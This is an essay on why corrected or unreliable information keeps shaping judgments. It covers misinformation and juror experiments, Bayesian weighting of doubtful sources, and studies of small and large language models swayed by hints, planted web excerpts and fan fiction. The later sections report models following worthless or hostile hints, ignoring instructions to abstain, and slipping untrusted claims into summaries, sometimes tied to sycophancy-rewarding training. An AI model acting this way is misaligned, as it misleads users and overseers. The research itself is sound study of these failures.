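In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. An early message implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had contributed to the fire. Some readers later learned that there had been no paint or cylinders, but they still used these materials to explain the fire, even when they could remember the correction. Psychologists call this form of residual influence the continued influence effect.

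Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the experiment online with the original 15 messages. Each stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and readers could not go back. The three groups read the same story except near the end:

| Group | Message 6 | Message 13 | Message 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Paint and gas cylinders on site | Injured firefighters have left hospital | The hall held stationery |
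| Correction | Paint and gas cylinders on site | No paint or cylinders were there | The hall held stationery |
| Correction with another cause | Paint and gas cylinders on site | No paint or cylinders were there | Signs of arson |

Readers then answered six questions that required inference, such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Two coders gave a point for each answer that blamed the paint or the cylinders. An answer that only mentioned "flammable things" scored no points, because a warehouse full of paper is flammable even without them. Further questions tested whether readers remembered the facts of the story and the correction.

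Among the 78 participants, both kinds of correction clearly reduced the number of answers blaming the paint or cylinders. Earlier studies had usually found that naming another cause, such as arson, reduces these answers more than only denying the false one, but the groups in this experiment were too small to show whether that is true. The experiment also lacked a group that never read about the paint, which would have shown how often people mention the false cause by guessing. Studies that include such a group generally find that corrected readers still mention the false cause more often than people who never read about it.

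### How much influence remains

The influence that remains after a false claim is corrected is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of −0.05, where 0 would mean that corrections had removed the effect. The result only just reached statistical significance. But corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. They worked better when the person who had made the claim withdrew it.

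Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, measured how far corrections move people's beliefs. The average correlation was 0.35, but it was 0.48 for false claims that researchers had invented and only 0.14 for those already circulating. The warehouse fire is an invented story that nobody had an opinion about beforehand, so experiments that use stories like it probably make correction look easier than it is.

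Researchers disagree about whether corrections work for scientific claims. Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín analysed 75 studies and found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, reject the conclusion that such corrections mostly fail. Chan and Albarracín explain in their published reply (2025) that they had combined several types of study, including some on continued influence. Combining them is a problem because a correction can greatly reduce belief in a false claim and still leave some of the claim's effect, so studies that measure the drop in belief and studies that measure the remaining effect can seem to disagree when they do not.

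The effect may also depend on the subject. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which participants formed an impression of a fictitious person and then learned that some of the information was false. They found mixed evidence that the false information still influenced participants.

Giving people another explanation is the best-supported remedy, though it often fails to remove the effect entirely. Without one, a reader who rejects the claim about gas cylinders has no explanation for the explosions. Corrections also seem to work better when they explicitly repeat the false claim, according to evidence cited by Connor Desai and Reimers. Researchers had worried that repetition would make the claim more familiar and therefore more believable.

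### Why the false claim survives

Psychologists have two main explanations, which could both be true. One is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but only the claim comes to mind easily when they answer a question. The other is that readers build a mental picture of the event as they read, using the false claim to explain other details, and never fully rebuild that picture after the correction.

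In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the second explanation on 435 people. Participants read about a waterworks that had shut down after fish died, supposedly because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. A later message retracted the accusation. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a trustworthy journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some participants learned how credible each source was just before reading its statement, and others only afterwards. The researchers also asked questions during the story to find out how participants understood the event at each stage.

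When people knew the sources before reading the statements, an accusation from a journalist had more lasting influence than one from a blogger, and a retraction from a journalist removed more of that influence. When they learned the sources only after reading, the sources' credibility made no difference to their final judgments, even though they had this information well before making them. If the problem lay only in what people recall when they answer, the late information should have helped. Hey and colleagues conclude that the damage occurs largely while people are making sense of the story, though they also report some effects that this alone could not explain.

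Some of the influence a claim keeps after it is retracted may be reasonable, since the retraction could be wrong. Researchers can call any of this influence an error only if they know how much weight the claim still deserved.

### Jurors told to disregard evidence

Courts rely on jurors' ability to ignore what they have heard. If a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, the judge tells the jury to disregard it. According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, appeals courts have repeatedly accepted this instruction as enough protection for defendants.

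Experiments with mock juries suggest that telling people to disregard information does not cancel its influence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. The instruction can even strengthen the effect. In an early experiment at the University of Chicago, mock jurors awarded average damages of $37,000 when they heard that the defendant was insured, and $46,000 when the judge told them to disregard the insurance.

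But much inadmissible evidence is true. Police may have recorded a genuine confession without a warrant, and a juror who wants the right verdict has a reason to use it. *Effective?* (2019), a post on a blog about juries, cites a 1997 experiment in which jurors followed the instruction to disregard evidence when the judge had excluded it because it lacked credibility, but not when the reason was a legal technicality. The pooled result therefore partly reflects jurors who saw no good reason to obey. Juries may do better than the average suggests when the evidence is actually unreliable, which is the closer parallel to a corrupted input.

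### What a person needs in order to correct a judgment

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the conditions for undoing an unwanted influence on one's judgment. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil has cheated, marks the pupil's essay, and then learns that the rumour was false. To correct the mark, she has to be aware that the rumour affected it and want to correct it. She also has to know in which direction and by how much the rumour changed the mark, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. If any of these conditions is missing, the corrected mark will probably still be wrong.

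Insight supplies only the awareness, and sometimes only part of it. The teacher may know that the rumour was false and assume that it therefore had no effect on her marking. The readers of the warehouse story who remembered the correction may have made the same assumption. The jurors knew they were supposed to ignore the illegal confession, but may have lacked the motivation.

The size of the influence is the hardest thing to know. The teacher can guess that the rumour lowered the mark, but she cannot tell whether it did so by two points or ten, because she cannot see the mark she would have given without the rumour. Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier experiments, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), found that warning people about a bias sometimes removed it and sometimes led them to adjust too little.

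People can also adjust too much. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* describes an experiment in which 83 students did a task that brought certain character traits to mind, then judged a person whose behaviour had both good and bad sides. Students who were not reminded of the task judged the person in line with those traits, while those who were reminded leaned the other way, possibly because they overcorrected for the influence. Later work by Richard Petty and Duane Wegener suggests that this happens because people correct according to their own theory of how a bias works. A mistaken theory can therefore introduce an error into a judgment that was sound.

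People also cannot always control how a false input affects them. The teacher can change a mark in her book, but if the rumour has made her dislike the pupil, she cannot simply decide to stop. Similarly, a person can report that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal but still be unable to see them that way. The pilot's procedure avoids both problems by basing the action on another source. The teacher could similarly ask a colleague who never heard the rumour to mark the essay.

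### When the warning comes loose from the claim

A person who correctly discounts a false claim today may fail to do so next month, because they may remember the claim but not the warning. Source monitoring is the process of working out where a memory came from. On the usual account, developed by the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, memories don't reliably record their source, so people infer it from cues such as how vivid a memory is and what else they recall with it. In some experiments on eyewitness memory, people saw an event and then read an inaccurate account of it. They sometimes remembered misleading details from the account as things they had seen, even though the researchers warned them that it contained such details.

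A discredited message can also become more persuasive with time. Carl Hovland and his colleagues noticed something similar while studying American soldiers in the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland called this a sleeper effect. Psychologists now use the term for cases in which a message comes with a discounting cue, such as an untrustworthy source or a note that the conclusion is false, and people believe the message more later than they did at first.

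Hovland first supposed that people forget the source, but in his follow-up studies participants could still name the untrustworthy source when asked. He then proposed that the source and the message become dissociated, so that people can still say who told them something but no longer think of the source whenever they think about the topic.

Other researchers had so much trouble reproducing the effect that some recommended giving up on it. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 16 experiments and replicated an earlier one to find out when the effect occurs. They found it mostly when the warning came after the message. They proposed that the warning acts like a second, opposing message, and that the later of the two loses its force sooner.

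*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. On average, people who had received a warning moved towards the message by 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and the later one. People who had seen no message moved by the same amount, so the average gives no sign of a true delayed increase. But messages from trusted sources lost 0.21 standard deviations of influence over time, so the discredited messages lasted better than the credible ones.

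Belief did increase under some conditions, although the average does not show it. It rose by about 0.25 when the warning came after the message and people had the knowledge or motivation to think about the message carefully. It stayed almost the same when the warning came first. Belief also rebounded only if the warning had held it down at first. The people most at risk are thus attentive readers who read an argument closely and then learn that they should not trust it. These findings rest on small experiments, with a median of 27 people in the groups that received warnings, and several of the conditions tended to occur together.

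In Kumkale and Albarracín's figures, people who had received a warning were still 0.19 standard deviations closer to the message's position immediately after reading it than people who had never seen it. At the later test the gap was 0.30. On average, then, the warnings did not eliminate the messages' influence, even at first.

Both this analysis and the experiment by Hey and colleagues support warning people about a bad source before they read it. Walter and Murphy's results seem to conflict with this, since rebuttals after the fact correlated with belief change at 0.38 and forewarnings at only 0.16. However, a forewarning may do little more than alert people that some false information is coming, whereas a rebuttal can address the particular claim and supply a better explanation. People can also be warned about the source early and given a rebuttal later.

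Repeating the warning when people are about to use the information may also help. The sleeper effect was larger in data sets where fewer participants remembered the warning, though only 11 data sets recorded this. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, some participants were reminded of the untrustworthy source just before the later test. Their agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations, while agreement among the others rose by 0.11. Neither change alone is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the pattern matches the dissociation theory's prediction. It suggests that a flag, a label that records that a belief is unreliable and why, helps only if it comes to mind together with the belief.

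## How much a known-unreliable input should count

Anyone who uses a source flagged as unreliable still has to decide how much weight to give it. They can calculate that weight if they know how often the source is right and how it goes wrong.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a claim H and evidence E, with the bar meaning "given", it states:

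P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same formula holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves a rule about odds:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the evidence adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the log-odds.

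Suppose an adviser answers four-option questions with accuracy r and, when he is wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. He picks B. If B is correct, the chance of his picking it was r. If another option is correct, the chance was (1 − r)/3, because he is wrong with probability 1 − r and picks B in a third of those cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3r/(1 − r), and the log-odds of B should shift by its logarithm. The last column below shows the result for someone who had put B at 40% beforehand.

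| Adviser's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Shift in log-odds | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.8 | 10% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 50% | 3 | +1.1 | 67% |
| 80% | 12 | +2.5 | 89% |
| 95% | 57 | +4.0 | 97% |

At 25% accuracy the adviser does no better than guessing, so his answer deserves no weight. Below 25%, his answer is evidence against the option he picks. The shift doesn't depend on B's starting probability, and the other three options keep their proportions to one another. Guo and colleagues used this rule as the benchmark for their hint experiments. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other.

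With k options, the likelihood ratio is (k − 1)r/(1 − r), where r is the probability that the input is right. The ratio equals 1 when r is 1/k. An adviser who is right 40% of the time therefore provides evidence for the answer he gives on a four-option question, but evidence against it on a yes-or-no question.

### An unreliable database

Suppose the warehouse agent has to judge whether a shelf is empty. One shelf in five is usually empty, so the agent starts with a 20% probability that this one is. The database has got worse and is now right only 60% of the time, whether a shelf is empty or stocked. For this shelf, the database returns "empty".

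The odds that the shelf was empty were 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The new odds are 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%. Counting shelves gives the same answer. Of 100 shelves, 20 are empty, and the database lists 12 of them as empty. It also lists 32 of the 80 stocked shelves as empty, so 12 of the 44 shelves it lists as empty are actually empty. The shelf is still probably stocked, even though the database is right more often than not, because empty shelves are uncommon.

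If the database were right only 10% of the time, it would list 2 of the 20 empty shelves and 72 of the 80 stocked ones as empty. A listing of "empty" would then lower the probability that a shelf is empty from 20% to about 3%.

A single accuracy figure is not always enough to decide how much an input should count. Suppose the database lists every empty shelf correctly but also lists half the stocked shelves as empty, and is still right for 60 shelves in 100. A listing of "stocked" is now certain to be true, while a listing of "empty" raises the probability that the shelf is empty from 20% to 33%.

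How much an answer should count also depends on how likely a faulty source is to give that answer. In the original example, one stock count in five was wrong. If the wrong counts are scattered over many numbers, the database will rarely return 46 by mistake, so a count of 46 is strong evidence that there are exactly 46 pumps. If the fault makes the database return 46 whenever it cannot read a record, the same count is much weaker evidence.

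### Repeated answers and shared errors

The agent might query the 60% database twice more and get "empty" both times. If the database is unreliable because of corrupted records, each query reads the same record and returns the same answer. Once the first answer was "empty", the next two were certain to be "empty" whether or not the shelf is. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 27%.

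An agent that treats the three returns as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times and gets 46%. It can easily make the same mistake with a spreadsheet, an email and a weekly stock report that all copy their figures from the database, because they look like three separate sources.

Errors can also be partly shared. Suppose a second query has an even chance of repeating the stored answer or of triggering a fresh reading with 60% accuracy. A second "empty" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.7 and raises the probability from 27% to 30%. An independent second reading would have raised it to 36%.

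### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

Often nobody has measured a source's accuracy. Suppose the agent thinks the database is equally likely to be 90% accurate or 30% accurate. For a single return, only the average of 60% matters, so "empty" again takes the agent to 27%.

The agent can now learn how accurate the database is. If a worker checks another shelf and finds that the database was right about it, 90% accuracy becomes three times as probable as 30% accuracy. The average accuracy rises to 75%, and the probability that the original shelf is empty rises to 43%. If the database was wrong about the other shelf, that probability falls to 13%. The agent can therefore learn more from one check of another shelf than from any number of repeated queries about the original one.

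Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, describe calibrating an instrument by testing it on cases where the answer is already known, as when an archaeologist tests a dating technique on artefacts with dates carved into them. They also show that when a doubtful instrument is compared with a second one that is itself likely to be unreliable, agreement on something improbable is a reason to distrust both.

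An agent with no idea how probable the two versions are can only give a range. Given "empty", that range is 10% to 69%, which is much vaguer than the 20% the agent started with.

### Judging a source by its own reports

If no outside check is available, the source's own reports may still reveal something about it. Bovens and Hartmann consider a source that is either fully reliable, and always correct, or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. Let h be the initial probability that the shelf is empty, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a randomiser returns "empty". In the simplest version of their model, one return of "empty" gives:

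P(empty) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

With h = 0.2, r = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the answer is 27%, the same as for the 60% database. That is no coincidence, since a source with a 20% chance of being perfect and an 80% chance of being a coin toss is right 60% of the time on average. But in this model repeated answers do count:

| Returns of "empty" | Probability the shelf is empty | Probability the source is reliable |
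|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 27% | 9% |
| Two | 33% | 17% |
| Three | 43% | 29% |

The first "empty" result reduces trust in the source, because the shelf was unlikely to be empty in the first place. Later "empty" results restore that trust, because a source answering at random would give three in a row only one time in eight.

The reasoning works only if an unreliable source produces a fresh answer each time, whereas a database with a corrupted record repeats the same one. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau says the model is limited because it treats unreliable sources as randomisers. An agent needs some idea of how a source fails before giving weight to its consistency.

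Two sources that agree are usually better evidence than one source that repeats itself. But if a randomiser would rarely give the answer in question, repetition is such a good sign of reliability that it can outweigh the benefit of a second source. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, two reports from the same instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis to 80%, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 77%.

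Further reports in favour of a hypothesis can make it less probable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that thieves visited a warehouse last night. If they did, the pumps and the hoses each have a 30% chance of being missing, independently of each other. If they did not, each chance is 5%. The scanner that checks the stock is equally likely to work correctly or to return "missing" at random nine times in ten. A "missing" result for the pumps raises the probability of theft to 56%, but a second "missing" result, for the hoses, lowers it to 53%. The second result is consistent with theft, but it is better explained by a scanner that returns "missing" for nearly everything.

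A source that is consistently wrong is harder to deal with. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes simulations in which agents received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief in a claim and their trust in the source. Some agents used Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others used one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. All started with moderate trust, and neither model enabled them to detect a systematic liar, because someone who has only the reports cannot tell consistent lies from consistent truth. Overall, these agents were hardly more accurate than agents that never changed their trust. Olsson's agents did better with liars when they were told how often claims of that kind were true, but they still made large errors.

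The database that is right 10% of the time is systematically wrong in this sense. The agent can lower its estimate to 3% only if someone has checked the database against the shelves.

### Sources that adapt

A dishonest person, unlike a faulty database, can change what he reports in response to how the agent uses it. Suppose a supplier wants the company to misjudge its stock, and only 10% of his messages have been true, so the agent has learned to treat each one as evidence of the opposite. Once the supplier notices, he can mislead the agent by telling the truth. If he correctly reports that a shelf is empty, the agent will put the probability that it is empty at 3%.

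Such a supplier can exploit any fixed weight, positive or negative, that the agent gives his messages. If his interests are completely opposed to the company's, the agent can protect itself by giving his messages no weight, and it cannot expect to do better against a supplier who plays well. The messages can regain some value if the two sides' interests partly overlap, or if the company checks some messages at random and penalises lies.

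Past accuracy is also a poor guide to an adversary's next message. The supplier may tell the truth about a hundred small orders to build a good record, then lie about a large one. How much his message about the large order should count depends on the likelihood ratio for that message, and his record on small orders may be little help in estimating it.

### Evidence against the claim and evidence against the source

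After the database returns "empty", the agent might see a photograph from this morning showing the shelf full, or read a notice that the database is faulty. Either should make the agent less confident that the shelf is empty, but for different reasons.

The philosopher John Pollock called evidence of these two kinds rebutting and undercutting defeaters. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) defines a rebutting defeater as a reason to deny the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. His example of undercutting is an object that looks red under a red light. The light is a reason to stop relying on how the object looks, but not a reason to think it is some other colour.

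An undercutter moves the source's likelihood ratio towards 1. If the agent learns that the database's answers are pure noise, it should return to its estimate before the query, 20%. If it concluded instead that the shelf must be stocked, it would be mistaking an undercutter for a rebuttal. Learning that the database is right only 10% of the time both undercuts and rebuts, because it removes the reason to think the shelf is empty and gives a reason to think it is stocked.

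Pollock did not use probabilities to measure how strong an argument is. In his system, a defeated inference gives no support to its conclusion. That works for a source that turns out to be worthless, but not for a database whose output should still get a ratio of 1.5. Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, shows how to handle reasons and defeaters within standard probability theory, where a defeater can weaken a reason without removing it.

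Whether an undercutter, which is evidence that an input was unreliable, can later lower an agent's confidence in a belief depends on what the agent recorded when the input arrived. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, discusses Jonathan Weisberg's puzzle about a father who sees that his daughter's new bike looks green, then suspects that a colleague has slipped him a drug that distorts colours. He ought to become less sure that the bike is green. But before he saw the bike, its colour and the drug were unrelated, and if all he learned was "the bike is green", the usual rules for updating keep them unrelated, so his suspicion about the drug cannot affect his belief about the bike.

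He could avoid the problem by updating on "the bike looks green", because the drug is clearly relevant to how the bike looks. Miller does not rely on this solution, since beliefs about how things look might also be open to doubt, and instead allows one experience to revise several beliefs at once. The simpler solution helps a lot in software. An agent that records "the database returned 'empty' at nine o'clock" can revise its estimate when it receives information about the fault, whereas one that records only "the shelf is empty" can no longer identify which belief the fault affects.

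### Doubting one's own reasoning

Sometimes the person doing the calculation is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

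Philosophers call her information about the altitude higher-order evidence, because it concerns her ability to reason rather than the fuel. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts it with an updated weather forecast, which may require someone to change their mind about tomorrow but gives them no reason to think they reasoned badly before. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall can also still see that they responded sensibly to what they knew at the time, whereas Aisha has to wonder whether her gauges ever supported her conclusion.

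One view is that Aisha should set her calculation aside and be about 50% confident in her conclusion, because that is her expected reliability. Otherwise, she could argue that her calculation is correct and that the hypoxia has therefore not affected her, which would be circular. The main objection is that she would be ignoring good evidence. Her gauges still show enough fuel, and a colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt it.

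Some philosophers, known as level-splitters, hold that she should stay confident about the fuel but also believe that her evidence probably does not support that confidence. This takes account of everything she knows. Strangely, though, if she did this on many flights, she could use her own conclusions to credit herself with an excellent record and then decide that hypoxia never affects her. Others, who defend "steadfast" views, think that she should keep her original belief and dismiss the worry. That makes it hard to explain why she should not set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers.

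When Aisha is deciding what to do, matching her confidence to her reliability seems the safest of these policies, because she cannot tell from the inside whether she is one of the pilots who got the sum right. But to apply it, she has to reason about how reliable she is, and if she has as much reason to doubt that reasoning as she has to doubt the sum, the policy gives her no stable answer. The colleague on the ground could settle the question by redoing the calculation.

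### The argument for discarding

Many people would say that a known-corrupted input should simply go. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The process that produced the input often gives false results.
2. An input from such a process gives no reason to believe its content.
3. An input that gives no reason for belief should not affect the conclusion.
4. If the input stays, it will affect the conclusion.
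5. Therefore, one should discard it.

Step 2 wrongly treats "often wrong" as "no better than chance". The 60% database is often wrong, but its returns still have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Even the 10% database is informative to someone who knows its record. Step 2 is true only of a source exactly at chance, or one whose errors nobody can predict well enough to use.

There is also a general argument against discarding an unreliable input. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson anticipated it in a 1931 paper. The reasoning is that someone who has seen the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it, and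 will do something else only if that now looks better. In this case the evidence is that the database returned "empty", which is true even when the shelf is full.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, like the agent whose answer ranged from 10% to 69%. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false even in its usual form. It also does not cover cases where an opponent changes his behaviour because he knows that the agent will read his messages.

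The most important exception here is an agent that cannot weigh the evidence properly. Step 4 of the argument is a claim about psychology and engineering, and is often true of jurors told to disregard evidence and of models given hints from worthless sources. An agent that overweights an input badly enough may do better without it, even though an ideal reasoner would benefit from it.

The warehouse example shows how this can go either way. Suppose the company earns $100 for promising an order when the shelf is stocked, pays a penalty for promising one when the shelf is empty, and earns nothing for refusing. The table gives the average result per order for an agent that ignores the 60% database, one that weights it correctly, and one that queries it three times and treats the answers as independent.

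| Penalty | Ignores the database | Weights it correctly | Counts it three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $20 | $24 | $24 |
| $200 | $40 | $40 | $32 |

With a $300 penalty, refusing the order is the better choice even if the chance of an empty shelf is only 27%. The agent that puts the chance at 46% also refuses, so its error costs nothing. With a $200 penalty, the agent should promise the order even after the database returns "empty", but the one that puts the chance at 46% refuses and loses profitable sales. If nobody can correct how that agent counts repeats, deleting the database's answers would gain the company $8 per order with the $200 penalty and lose it $4 per order with the $300 penalty.

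## Retrieved text from sources known or suspected to be false

Whether an agent should keep or delete a doubtful input depends partly on how badly it would misjudge that input. Researchers can measure this error in a language model by telling it how reliable a text is, then comparing how much the text shifts its answer with the shift implied by the likelihood ratio. Search engines rarely state how reliable a document is, and someone may have planted it, so a model that uses retrieval also has to work out which documents to trust.

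### Advice from a professor, a friend and a dog

In October 2026 Guo and colleagues published the hint experiments that earlier sections used as an example. They took four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test of exam-style knowledge, and added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", choosing X without regard to whether it was right. Other versions replaced "A professor" with "My friend" or "My dog".

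A single answer is weak evidence of a hint's strength, because a model that already favoured the suggested option will usually choose it with or without the hint. The researchers therefore asked the model each question up to 500 times without a hint and up to 500 times with each hint. The model reasoned in writing every time, and they counted how often its final answer was the suggested option. If a model chose that option in 50 of 500 runs without the hint and in 275 of 500 with it, the probability rose from 10% to 55%, a shift of 2.4 in log-odds.

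They did this for 800 questions in each of three small models: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. The average shift was nearly constant for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%. A dog's opinion added 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, while a professor's added 3.86 and 3.42. A friend's opinion added about as much as a dog's. The hint also barely changed the proportions among the other three options.

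Bayes' theorem prescribes this pattern for a source of fixed accuracy, so the models adjusted their answers in the right way but too much. A shift of 2.40 would be appropriate for an adviser who is right 79% of the time, and a dog would not be that accurate on MMLU.

The effect depended on the source, but it also varied a lot between questions. When the dog had a large effect on the answer to a question, the friend usually did too.

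### When the prompt states the accuracy

Guo and colleagues then replaced the dog with a predictor whose accuracy was stated. They tested nine accuracy levels on 200 questions per model, and the table shows seven of those levels.

| Declared accuracy | Shift required | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rules the option out | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
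| 50% | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| 75% | +2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| 100% | Makes the option certain | +4.4 | +2.1 |

Both models' shifts grew much more slowly with the predictor's accuracy than they should have. Qwen gave the 95% accurate predictor almost exactly the right weight, but only because it treated nearly every predictor as a good one. It shifted as far for a predictor at chance as it should have for one with 83% accuracy. Gemma hardly distinguished between the predictors.

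Even models this small can move away from a suggested option. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A predictor with 0% accuracy that picks X also rules X out, but the model has to infer this from the accuracy figure. An operator who knows that a source is always wrong may therefore get better results by telling the model that the source's answer is false than by stating the source's accuracy. This does not help with the warehouse database, which is right more often than not.

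Describing the source as hostile reduced the hint's influence more than stating a low accuracy did. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was only about +0.44 in both models, enough to move an option from 50% to 61%. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

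Guo and colleagues also placed hints inside a mock web page excerpt, presented as a retrieval system would present it. In one version, they introduced the excerpt as untrusted and told the model not to rely on its answer. The warning reduced the professor's effect from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma. The dog's effect also fell by about half.

A possible cause is training that rewards a model for agreeing with people. To see what such training could do, the researchers built a tiny model that received hints from two sources, one informative and one pure noise. They rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint. Afterwards, the model also followed hints from the noise source, though the informative source still had more influence. The researchers do not claim that this explains the behaviour of the three language models, whose training they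 could not observe.

All three language models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The leading models are much larger, so the figures in the table are not estimates for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Guo and colleagues lacked the resources for hundreds of runs per question even on models with 70 billion parameters. Studies of larger models have measured the effect of unreliable text in less detail, but several found similar failures.

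### Fan fiction in a factual summary

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents labelled with web addresses instead of accuracy figures. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote them in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to fan fiction and the message board 4chan. The prompt told each model to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy.

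The test has three tasks. In one, the only document that answers the question is a bad one, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In another, a good and a bad document give different figures. In the last, the model writes a factual summary with one good and one bad document in front of it, and another model checks whether anything from the bad one has got in. These are the failure rates when the bad document was fan fiction and the good one, where there was one, came from Britannica:

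| Model | Repeated the story's figure when it was the only source | Answered wrongly when Britannica disagreed | Used the story in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always sided with Britannica, so it could tell which source was better. It still repeated the fan fiction when it had no other source, and nearly half of its summaries contained something from the story. The models seem to reject bad information far more readily when they have a replacement for it, much as people do in experiments on the continued influence effect.

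In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story only if another document confirmed it. No other document did, but the summary still said that the agency may run grants "such as a Climate Resilience Grant Program", a name found only in the story. The only trace of the warning in the summary was the word "may", which does not show where the claim came from.

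The scoring on the single-source task is strict because only abstaining earns credit. A story can contain true details, and a user might find it useful to be told that fan fiction gives a figure of $9.5 billion and that no reliable source confirms it. But the prompt included an instruction to abstain, and the models mostly gave the figure anyway.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The models that reasoned before answering did much better when the sources disagreed, so the figures for that task probably overstate how often current models fail. Reasoning helped less with summaries, where o3 did worse than GPT-4o.

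### Text that gives no reason to change an answer

Text that makes no false claim and is irrelevant to the question can also affect a model's choice. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied what they call passive exposure in *Reading Too Much into Context*, where a model encounters extra text that nobody has asked it to endorse. Their September study covered eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7.

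Each model faced 24 everyday work choices, such as whether to check something once more or go ahead. Without extra text, Claude Opus 4.7 took the less cautious option 41% of the time. That share fell to 1% after it read an account of defects and delays, and rose to 83% after it read an account of things going well. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 50%, 1% and 67%.

These shifts may not be mistakes, because a report of defects might be a good reason to check again. Zheng and colleagues therefore also set tasks with a right answer, but only for the study's five models with downloadable weights. In one task, the model had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading a review of something not on the list, such as the packaging. The reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability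 by 19 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17. Which product the review mentioned apparently mattered much more than whether it praised or criticized that product.

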